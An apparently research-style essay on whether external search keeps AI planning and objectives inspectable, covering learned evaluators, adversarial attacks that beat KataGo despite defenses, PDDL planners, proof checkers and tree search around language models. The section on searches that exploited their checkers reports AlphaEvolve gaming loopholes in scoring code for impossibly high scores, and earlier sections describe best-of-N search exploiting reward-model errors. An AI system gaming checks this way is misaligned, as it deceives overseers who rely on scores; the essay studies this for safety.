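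The number of sequential steps matters more here than the number of parameters. A small recurrent network like the DRC can still plan far ahead, so it would offer much less protection as an evaluator than a shallow network without memory.

This approach is practical only when a program can simulate actions accurately and with little compute. The rules of chess are exact and take almost no time to apply, so Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second. Predicting how a person will respond to a message requires a learned world model, probably a large one, and the search would have to run it on every branch of the tree. That model could also contain a search of its own, so shrinking the evaluator would leave much of the problem unsolved.

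The developer still needs a source of good training scores. If those scores come from a large network, as Stockfish's do, that network may look ahead, and the small network may copy its mistakes. But the finished system can leave out the large network and run only the small evaluator and the readable search.

Competition has pushed Stockfish away from the simplest evaluators. A learned evaluator made Stockfish 12 much stronger than its predecessors, and the team removed the hand-written scoring rules entirely in Stockfish 16.1, so people can still read how it searches but not how it scores a position. Version 16.1 also added a second, smaller network for quick evaluations, which the team retired in version 19 because it had weakened play in some positions.

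## What a search tree reveals about the objective when the evaluator is learned

External search is supposed to let people inspect the objective as well as the procedure. When the evaluator is learned, as in Stockfish, how well this works depends on how much of the objective people can recover from the search tree.

### What a saved tree contains

A saved search tree lists every action the program considered, with each action's prior probability, visit count and average score. It also shows the line the program finally preferred.

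Suppose the agent from the first section, which learned to reach red doors, used an external tree search with a learned value network. In a maze with a blue door and a red box, the saved tree might show 85 visits and an average score of 0.9 for the route to the box, and 15 visits and an average score of 0.2 for the route to the door (these numbers are invented). Before the agent moved, people could see that it was about to go to the box and rated the door much lower.

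The tree would not show why the value network output 0.9. The network might be responding to the box's color, its shape or its position in a corner, and any of these would produce the same tree. In the training mazes, where every door was red, the tree would have looked as the developers wanted.

An external planner makes it easier to investigate further because the evaluator is a separate component. People can give the evaluator a maze with a blue box, or with a red box in the middle, and read the score without letting the agent act. Mikulik described this benefit of knowing which part of the system supplies the objective. But this is still a test of behavior, and it covers only the cases people think to try.

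Board games make this problem look easier than it is because their rules define who has won. People therefore know what AlphaZero's value network is supposed to estimate and can compare its estimates with finished games. When a reward model rates a chatbot's answers, there is no final result to correct its scores against, and those scores are the search's only information about the objective.

### Four combinations of world model and evaluator

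What people can read also depends on where the planner's world model comes from.

| World model | Evaluator | Example | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Hand-written | Deep Blue | Actions, positions, scores and the reasons for the scores |
| Hand-written | Learned | AlphaZero, recent versions of Stockfish | Actions, positions and scores |
| Learned | Hand-written | A driving planner that predicts traffic with a network and penalizes collisions by a fixed rule | Actions, scores and the scoring rule, plus the predicted traffic if the network outputs it in a readable form |
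| Learned | Learned | MuZero | Actions and scores |

With Deep Blue, a programmer could trace a surprising score to the rule that produced it. That rule might still be a poor guide to winning, and search can exploit loopholes in hand-written scoring, as later examples of fooled proof checkers show. But people can find and fix the faulty code.

The driving planner has a readable objective, but it applies it to a network's predictions. If the network wrongly predicts that a truck will brake, the planner may choose a route that avoids a collision only if the truck does brake. People can catch such mistakes afterwards by comparing the prediction with what the truck did.

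MuZero's tree is harder to check. The system trains its world model only to predict rewards, values and the search's choice of actions, not the next board or screen. Each node is therefore an array of numbers that need not correspond to any situation a person would recognize.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the rewards predicted by MuZero's world model with the real ones, using 20 to 30 agents trained on each of three simple tasks. The predictions were accurate over short sequences of actions but got worse as the sequences got longer, even when the agent followed its usual behavior. They were also worse for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the search relied on the world model alone, without the policy network's guidance or the value network's estimates, it did much worse in one task than the same search with an exact simulator,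 and it failed completely in the other two.

These errors limit what a reader can learn from MuZero's tree. Someone checking the agent for safety would want to know how it rates unusual actions, but its predictions are least reliable on those branches. A wrong score could come from either the world model or the evaluator, and the reader can't tell which from the tree.

Making states readable may not hurt performance much, at least in simple environments. Hamrick and colleagues also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct its observations, which made the world model slightly more accurate and left the agent's behavior much the same. This change would move MuZero up to AlphaZero's level in the table. Its positions would be readable, though possibly wrong, and its scores would still come without reasons.

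### Predicting the agent's next actions

Even an unexplained plan is useful for predicting what an agent will do. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained four kinds of agent to play Sokoban:

- MuZero, which uses a hand-written tree search.
- Thinker, which learns for itself how to plan with a learned world model.
- The DRC, the recurrent network that plans in its activations.
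- IMPALA, a network with no planner and no memory.

A separate network for each agent learned to predict that agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The predictor for MuZero was right 40% of the time when given only the current board and action, and 87% of the time when also given the most visited line in MuZero's tree. Thinker's plans helped its predictor about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately.

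The result supports external planners, but the comparison with the DRC needs care. The predictor had to learn to interpret the DRC's raw activations from 50,000 examples, whereas Bush and colleagues recovered detailed plans with probes designed for the purpose. Chung and colleagues also trained their agents for only 25 million steps, compared with a billion for the original DRC. Their MuZero used a world model trained to predict the screen, so the predictor received readable states that standard MuZero would not have provided.

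The readable world model helped with another kind of prediction. The researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and trained predictors to tell whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The plans of MuZero and Thinker improved these predictions, but the activations of the DRC and IMPALA did not, probably because nothing in training pushed those networks to represent a color that never affected their reward.

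An accurate simulator can also give good predictions without an external planner. When Chung and colleagues ran the DRC and IMPALA forward in an accurate learned simulator, they predicted both actions and visits to the blue square better than they could from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. They then made the simulator less accurate in three ways: shrinking it, adding random failures to the agent's moves, and obscuring the agent's position. Predictions of actions from plans generally suffered less than those from simulation. Plans are therefore most valuable where people cannot simulate the environment well, which includes most of the real world.

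An observer can predict an agent's actions well without knowing its objective. A passenger who can see a taxi's route on a screen knows the next five turns, but may not know whether the driver is avoiding traffic or running up the fare. Predicting actions and inferring the objective also rely on different parts of the search tree. Chung and colleagues found that showing the predictor MuZero's three most visited lines was no better than showing it one, because the agent usually follows the first. For inferring the objective, the rejected lines matter more, since they show what the planner gave up and how it scored those options.

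### How search selects for evaluator errors

A learned evaluator makes mistakes, and a search that picks the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one that the evaluator overrates, even if the evaluator is right on average.

Suppose several plans are equally good, and the evaluator's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. On average, the evaluator overrates that plan by about 1.5 with 10 candidates, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. The score in the tree is therefore least trustworthy for the plan the system is about to carry out.

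A larger search can find better plans even when the evaluator overrates the winner. If the plans' true quality and the evaluator's error both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan among 100 candidates will have an average score of about 3.5, half of it real quality and half error. With 1,000 candidates, the average score rises to 4.6 and the real quality rises from 1.8 to 2.3.

The outcome changes if the evaluator is badly wrong about a few unusual candidates. Suppose a flaw in the evaluator gives one plan in 200 a score of 6 although its true quality is −1. The chance that a search includes such a plan is 5% with 10 candidates, 39% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. More search therefore raises the average quality of the chosen plan at first but then lowers it, from about 1.0 with 10 candidates to 0.7 with 100 and −1.0 with 1,000.

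*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured this rise and fall in language models using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small reward model, on questions with known answers.

| Questions | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512 with a penalty for unusual answers |
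|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

The penalty comes from a second network, which learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. If its prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike those that the reward model can judge reliably, so the program lowers the answer's score. The penalty reduced the damage on all three sets of questions, although accuracy still fell from its peak.

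A weak reward model causes part of the drop in accuracy. On all three sets, choosing the answer with the smallest penalty and ignoring the reward model's score beat ordinary best-of-N sampling at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, this penalty-only method reached 22.1%, twice the accuracy of the method that combines the score and the penalty. A better evaluator would presumably allow more search before accuracy fell.

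Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimated how much more. They considered one correct candidate among n, with a true quality that exceeds the others' by Δ, and an evaluator whose errors have a standard deviation of σ. The best-scoring wrong candidate should start to overtake the correct one when n exceeds roughly

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This limit is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is twice σ, and 91 if Δ is three times σ. A modest improvement in the evaluator can therefore support a much larger search.

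One test used beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions after each reasoning step and extends them. With a reward model trained to score individual steps, searching over 16 candidates per step improved the accuracy of three language models by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. When the search instead favored the steps that were most predictable under the language model itself, one model's accuracy didn't change and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points.

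Independent errors can't explain those losses. In the paper's formula, the correct candidate has the highest average score, so choosing by score beats choosing at random on average, however noisy the evaluator is. If the losses aren't due to chance, the evaluator must have systematically favored some wrong steps, perhaps because they were fluent.

Such errors also waste computation. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with sampling many complete solutions, counting a problem as solved if any final solution was correct. On competition mathematics, beam search guided by a learned value model did better than sampling when each method produced one solution, but worse at four and about 20 percentage points worse at 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures they examined, the search had found a partial solution that could have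 led to the right answer, but the evaluator had caused it to discard every such path.

That comparison favors plain sampling, because a real system would still have to choose among the 32 solutions. But it does show that evaluator errors early in the search can cause a tree to omit good plans. Someone reading the saved tree would find those plans cut off with low scores and no explanation.

Developers can also weaken the selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a method that chooses among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher-scoring ones, so that it doesn't always pick a single overrated answer. MuZero's policy network has a similar effect. He et al. found that it steers the search towards actions for which the world model is more accurate. A developer who removes the policy network to keep search out of the weights would lose this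 protection.

Tree search in games is partly protected against evaluator errors because it averages many evaluations from each branch and examines the opponent's replies. Neither safeguard works well if the evaluator makes the same mistake throughout a branch.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program built on AlphaZero's design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running at 4,096 visits per move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

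The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often changes this estimate only one move before the capture. Until then, someone watching its estimates would have thought it was winning.

More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. The larger budget is about 2,400 times the search used in the original test and takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Extra visits help little because the network misevaluates the ring in position after position, so the average over a branch is wrong too. Only lines that reach the capture can correct the error, and the policy network probably gives those lines little weight.

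The readable program did make one earlier weakness easy to fix. Wang and colleagues first found an attack that made KataGo pass too early and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They added a hand-written rule that forbids passing while a pass could still change the result, and the same attacker then lost all 1,000 games. No one has a comparably simple rule for the ring, because the mistake is in the network's evaluation of the position.

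KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers found variations that worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested newer versions of this defense and two other defenses. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks combine information from neighboring points.

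| Defending network | Attacker's win rate with less search by the defender | Attacker's win rate with more search by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before the defenses | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| The same, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| The same, May 2024 | Not reported here | 56% at 65,536 |
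| Nine rounds of training, last attacker in the series | Not reported here | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training, newly trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Not reported here | 78% at 65,536 |

The December 2023 figure for 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI. Every defended network in the table still lost many games to some attacker. The table doesn't rank the defenses, because each row involves a different attacker and some attackers trained for longer than others. The newly trained attacker in the nine-round experiment needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

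That attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used eight times as many visits. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. More search can therefore compensate for some evaluator errors but not others, and a developer may not know in advance which kind a network has.

Tseng and colleagues found that training against a fixed attack took little compute and was effective, but didn't protect against variations that people find no harder to handle. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network: it gave away two stones for no benefit. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games at 512 visits.

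In these games, an opponent found positions that the evaluator misjudged. In an open-ended task, a planner that searches for high scores can find such positions without an opponent. Go also has a known objective, so the researchers could prove that the evaluator was wrong by playing the games to the end. If a task has no final score and the evaluator consistently overrates some outcome, the planner will pursue that outcome, and the error will be hard to distinguish from an unintended goal.

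### Looking inside the evaluator

Explaining a learned score means examining the network that produced it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in only one. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. Researchers can look for the cause of the mistake in these channels, but the findings don't yet explain it.

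Other researchers have tried to describe what evaluators represent in terms people can use. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Their method starts from concepts people already have, so it can't find new ones.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to people but that they could learn. Their method uses the search tree as well as the activations. The tree separates the lines AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, so researchers can look for features of the activations that distinguish them. The team then taught the resulting concepts to four grandmasters and measured what the grandmasters learned.

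This is probably the best use of a search tree with unexplained scores, because it uses the rejected lines as evidence of what the network scores highly. It is also slow, and it needed some of the world's best players to interpret the results. A concept that helps a grandmaster choose better moves explains part of how the evaluator scores positions, but other features could still determine its score in an unfamiliar position.

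Human concepts may also become harder to find in the layers closest to a network's output. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones.

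## Language models that hand problems to symbolic planners, solvers and proof checkers

People can read a search objective that was written by hand, which avoids the main weakness of a learned evaluator. Several systems get this benefit by connecting a language model to conventional software, such as a planner, a proof checker or a program that computes a score. The model writes either a formal description of the problem or a candidate solution, and the software works on what the model wrote, even if the user meant something else.

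### A delivery request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an assistant to deliver a parcel to the clinic and then return the van to the depot. The assistant is a language model connected to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Many of these planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which divides a task into two files.

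The domain file is the world model. It describes what each action requires and what it changes: to drive along a road, the van must be at one end, and afterwards it is at the other. In this invented example, people wrote the domain file in advance. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. The language model writes a new one for each request:

```
(:objects van - vehicle  parcel - package  depot clinic - place)
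(:init (at van depot) (at parcel depot)
       (road depot clinic) (road clinic depot))
(:goal (at parcel clinic))
```

The planner returns three actions: load the parcel, drive to the clinic and unload. The model puts these into ordinary language and tells the user the delivery is planned. Every action is legal, and no shorter plan reaches the stated goal. But the van ends up at the clinic, because the model left `(at van depot)` out of the goal. If the model had included that condition, the planner would have added the drive back.

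A planner cannot detect this kind of omission. A plan that meets every condition still meets the rest when one is dropped, so dropping a condition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Leaving out a starting fact usually does, because classical planners treat unlisted facts as false. Without `(road depot clinic)`, the van could not leave the depot and the planner would find no plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that planners reliably expose errors such as missing objects and incomplete starting facts when these make a problem invalid or unsolvable.

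Anyone who knows PDDL can check for a wrong goal by comparing one line of the file with the request, which is far easier than looking for an objective in a network's weights.

### LLM+P and LLM-Modulo

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) implements this pipeline with GPT-4 and the planner Fast Downward. An expert supplied each domain file, and GPT-4, given one worked example, wrote each problem file. The tests covered 20 tasks in each of seven domains, such as stacking blocks and mixing cocktails.

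When GPT-4 planned alone with a worked example, it found correct plans for at most half of the tasks in any domain. With the planner, it solved at least 85% of the tasks in five of the seven domains. In Termes, where a robot builds structures from blocks, GPT-4 and the planner solved 20%, and in Floortile, where robots paint patterns on floor tiles, they solved none. Most failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were connected, so the planner could not find a solution. Without the worked example, GPT-4 and the planner solved no tasks in any domain.

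*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) proposes that a language model suggest candidate plans and external verifiers check them against an explicit model of the task. If a plan fails, the system can ask for another. This is also external search, since a hand-written program decides which candidates to accept. But the network generates the candidates, and the verifiers' verdicts don't show how. In LLM+P, the planner generates the candidates too, so people can inspect the whole search.

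LLM+P produces a readable goal and a plan that provably reaches it. Liu and colleagues added the planner after GPT-4 had been trained, so LLM+P doesn't test the argument that external search keeps search out of a network.

### How accurately models write specifications

Current models write much better problem files than GPT-4 did, but a pipeline can still accept a wrong one. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) checked that each file followed PDDL's syntax and the domain's rules, and that a planner could find a plan that a separate validator accepted. A second call to a language model then compared the file with the original description. If a file failed, the model had up to two chances to repair it.

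For three classical domains, the researchers could also test whether a file described the same problem as a reference written in advance. The files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote matched the reference in 93% to 100% of cases. The lowest figure came from GPT-5.5 working without an example, when the pipeline accepted all 59 files although four described a different problem.

The results were less clear for PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds durations and quantities such as fuel. The pipeline accepted 93% to 100% of the two models' files, but only 7% to 25% had the same structure as the reference. This test is strict because two files can describe the same task in different ways, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. The researchers also found real mistakes, including missing starting quantities and missing instructions about what the plan should minimize. Without those instructions,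 a planner can return a valid plan that wastes fuel or time.

The final check by a language model was often wrong. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 decisions by the smaller model GPT-4.1 mini and agreed with 13. The model had accepted 12 files, including three that did not match the description, and rejected 12 others, including eight that did match. Repairs based on the checks could also make the results worse. In one set of domains, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files that matched the reference structure fell from 67% to 57% after repair.

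Informal requests are harder to translate than the fairly formal descriptions in these benchmarks. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six models they tested translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. The errors came from ambiguous wording and goals that the domain file could not express well. A 4% error rate may be acceptable in game testing, where a person can rerun a failed test, but not for a robot that acts on every plan.

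A language model can also write the domain file, so people no longer supply the world model. If the language model gets a rule wrong, the planner can produce a plan that works only under the mistaken rules. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 23 domains that tests for this by running the plans in a separate simulator. Outside a benchmark, someone has to build a simulator or try the plan in the real world.

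### Planning without a planner

When Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that language models can't plan, tests supported the claim. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine models with Fast Downward and found that none planned robustly.

Newer models have overturned that conclusion. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models finished PDDL files and no tools, so the test measured planning rather than translation into PDDL. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with solutions of more than 1,000 steps, and checked every plan with a validator. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. The researchers also made a second version of each task, replacing every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

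| System | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner tested) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's reasoning showed that it sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle despite the random names. It never did so in four of the domains, yet the random names reduced the number of tasks it solved there only from 141 to 134. Memory of familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

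These results matter for the safety argument because training has produced strong planning ability in a model that used no external planner in the test. Much of that planning happens in written reasoning, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens per task, and the scores don't measure how much happens in the activations. They also don't establish that the model searches. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, which always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives.

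Developers still have reasons to use a planner. A classical planner often solves a task in seconds on an ordinary processor, while the language models need clusters of specialized chips. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and many can prove that no shorter plan exists. But if a model can plan well enough alone, a developer who wants readable search may have to insist on the planner for safety, since performance no longer requires it.

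### Proof search with a proof checker

In mathematics, the explicit component can be a proof checker. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a program can check every step. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, searches for proofs in Lean. A language model proposes the next step and estimates how promising an unfinished proof is, a tree search explores combinations of steps, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

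The final evaluator, Lean, is therefore hand-written, even though the guidance is learned. If the model overrates a hopeless line of argument, the search wastes time on it, but Lean will not accept the result as a proof.

AlphaProof uses AlphaZero's training method to train its language model on the proofs it finds. Training therefore pushes the network to absorb what the search discovers, as it does in AlphaZero. Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct, but it doesn't limit what the network computes while searching for that proof.

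Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who translates a claim about ordinary subtraction without allowing for this may prove a different claim. This is the same kind of mistake as the missing van condition, and people have to catch it by reading the formal statement.

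Researchers can also use AlphaProof to check results from other systems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), the program-search system AlphaEvolve found a new construction for a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote a proof in ordinary mathematical language, and AlphaProof turned it into a Lean proof for the three-dimensional version. The four-dimensional argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

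### Program search with a coded score

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to improve computer programs. It starts with a few simple programs and repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks some of the best programs so far and puts them in the language model's prompt.
2. The model writes modified versions.
3. A hand-written evaluator runs each new program and gives it a numerical score.
4. High-scoring programs become candidates for the next prompt.

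In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search procedure. It might have 100 seconds to look for a tight packing of hexagons, and its score is the quality of the best packing it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of 67 problems and matched it in 36.

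AlphaEvolve's search results accumulate in its collection of programs, which people can read. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe any step that trains the language model on these results. So, at least during a run, AlphaEvolve avoids the direct pressure that AlphaZero and AlphaProof put on their networks to absorb search results. A developer could still use the programs as training data later.

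Georgiev and colleagues found that the evolved search procedures were often hard to interpret, even though their code could be read. The mathematical objects these procedures produced were well defined and could be studied.

External search can make up for a weaker language model on some problems. In one comparison, a cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one to improve a bound, but cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

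| System | What is learned | What is explicit | Are search results trained back into the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | Translation of the request into a problem file | Domain file, planner and, once written, the goal | No |
| LLM-Modulo | Candidate plans | Verifiers and the rule for accepting a plan | Not required |
| AlphaProof | Proof steps and estimates of progress | Tree search, formal statement and proof checker | Yes |
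| AlphaEvolve | Changes to programs | Selection procedure, programs and scoring code | Georgiev and colleagues describe no such step |

### Searches that exploited their checkers

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring code instead of real solutions. The clearest case came from the first problem they tried, where AlphaEvolve had to propose a mathematical function and the score depended on integrals, which measure the area under a curve. The scoring code estimated these integrals numerically. Such methods typically use a function's height at a limited number of points, so they can miss a sharp spike between two of them. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed highly irregular functions that exploited the estimates and received impossibly high scores.

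Mathematicians had already proved that no function could score above 0.411, so any higher score had to be false. Most practical tasks have no such limit to check against. Georgiev and colleagues wrote that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only functions made of flat steps of fixed width. The area under such a function is simple to compute, so this would remove the loophole.

Other loopholes arose because a condition that had to hold everywhere was checked only at selected points. For example, a function that must never be negative can pass the check and still be negative between those points. A stricter checker can close such gaps, but it usually runs more slowly, and the search has to call it many times. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast checker that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. AlphaEvolve also found ways to exploit cheap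 language models when they were part of the scoring.

As in the delivery example, a score can leave out part of what people want even if the code has no bug. In one problem, the goal was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that could be placed on an n × n grid so that each row and column had exactly one uncovered square. The researchers prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that were perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, but when the researchers tested one of them on other grid sizes, its results were inconsistent.

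People could find these mistakes by reading the scoring code and examining the winning candidates. But they had to suspect a mistake first, and a high score from a flawed checker looks the same as a real success.

A surprising score can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In a problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers made a certain inequality true, and they used AlphaEvolve to check this by searching for counterexamples for all the other pairs. It ruled out fewer pairs than they expected. When they examined the polynomials it had found, they realized they had overlooked the effect of the problem's requirement that the roots add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities based on this result, and another mathematician later proved both.

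## Tree search around a language model and search written in its own text

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve keep their search in a program around the language model. In 2023, researchers used the same approach for general reasoning problems. Within two years, developers were training models to write out the search in their own text.

### Tree of Thoughts

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. A bad first step can make 24 unreachable, and a language model that writes straight through to an answer doesn't go back to fix it.

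Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, put a hand-written search program around GPT-4. For each of the three equations, the program goes through the same cycle:

1. It asks GPT-4 to propose next steps from each partial solution.
2. It asks GPT-4 three times whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. The possible answers are "sure", "maybe" and "impossible".
3. It keeps the five partial solutions with the best ratings and drops the rest.

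On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with the search program. When the program kept only one partial solution at each step, it solved 45%. Chains of thought solved only 49% even when a game counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. About 60% of the chains had failed by the end of the first equation.

This is external search, and it required no extra training. The evaluator is unusual because GPT-4 gives its ratings in words. To judge 5, 5 and 14, for example, it can try 5 + 5 + 14 = 24. Each rating can therefore involve a little search in text within the program's own search.

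### One game model, two kinds of search

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches using one model, a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that reads and writes only board games in text form. Its training data included 3.1 billion chess positions for which Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning after each move.

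Given a position, the model lists the legal moves with an estimate for each and then names the best one. It can also write out the board that results from a move, and did so correctly at least 99.6% of the time, even on randomly generated positions that would never arise in a normal game.

For external search, the researchers used a version of AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search in which the model, not the rules of chess, supplied the legal moves and new positions, along with the scores. The world model was learned, but people could read the positions it produced because every node contained a board written as text. The program excluded a node from the search if the model's output was badly formatted, but this check can't catch a properly formatted board with a piece on the wrong square.

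| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,923 | Not reported |
| 100 | 2,988 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 3,088 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 3,131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3,157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3,209 | 729 seconds |

The researchers estimated these ratings from games against Stockfish, which had two seconds per move, using Stockfish's published blitz ratings. They warn that the figures for the versions with search are inaccurate, because a program that takes 12 minutes per move could not play blitz. The gain from search is still clear within the tournament, where the model rated 340 points higher with 2,000 simulations than without search.

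The first 100 simulations added only 65 points, compared with about 800 for Braun's self-trained chess network. The game model was much stronger to begin with and had been trained on Stockfish's evaluations, so it had probably already learned much of what a short search would find.

### From a tree to training text

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to write out a search tree and choose a move from it, with no program directing the search. They call this "internal search", although the search takes place in the model's output text.

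To create the training examples, they started from a position, took the five best moves and repeated this for the positions that followed, up to three levels beyond the first evaluation. Stockfish scored the positions. The researchers then turned each tree into a sequence of text, following minimax, the rule that a player should assume the opponent will choose the best reply. A simplified, invented example might read as follows, with each number giving the player's chance of winning as a percentage:

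```
breadth 2, depth 1
first estimate: A 60, B 55
after A: best reply leaves 30
after B: best reply leaves 52
updated estimate: A 30, B 52
play B
```

The first line specifies how many moves the model should examine and how far to follow them. The researchers trimmed the trees to many sizes so that the model would learn to follow these settings. They then trained the model for another 20,000 steps on a mixture of 40% search examples and 60% ordinary game data.

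In a test on 5,980 positions, 99.6% of the model's trees had the requested shape wherever the number of legal moves allowed it. The model also played better when asked for a larger tree. In one position, its first estimate favored a losing move, but after following its top three moves one step further, it switched to the only winning move.

AlphaZero's network has to predict the search's result in one forward pass, whereas the game model is also trained on the intermediate steps and can write them down before it chooses a move. This part of its training therefore puts less pressure on it to fit the whole search into its activations. The same isn't true of its first estimates, because the model still has to predict Stockfish's evaluations without writing anything out.

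A written tree with the correct shape also doesn't guarantee that the model follows the procedure. In the external version, the program always plays the most visited move, so the tree is a reliable record of how it chose. In the written version, the last line comes from another forward pass, which could ignore the scores above it. The improvement with larger trees suggests that the model does use the scores. A more direct test would be to change a score in the written tree and see whether the final move changes.

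### DeepSeek-R1 and the move to learned reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search on general reasoning problems and gave it up. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an attempt modeled on AlphaZero. The developers prompted a language model to divide its answers into steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to find good answers, and trained the model and a value network on the results.

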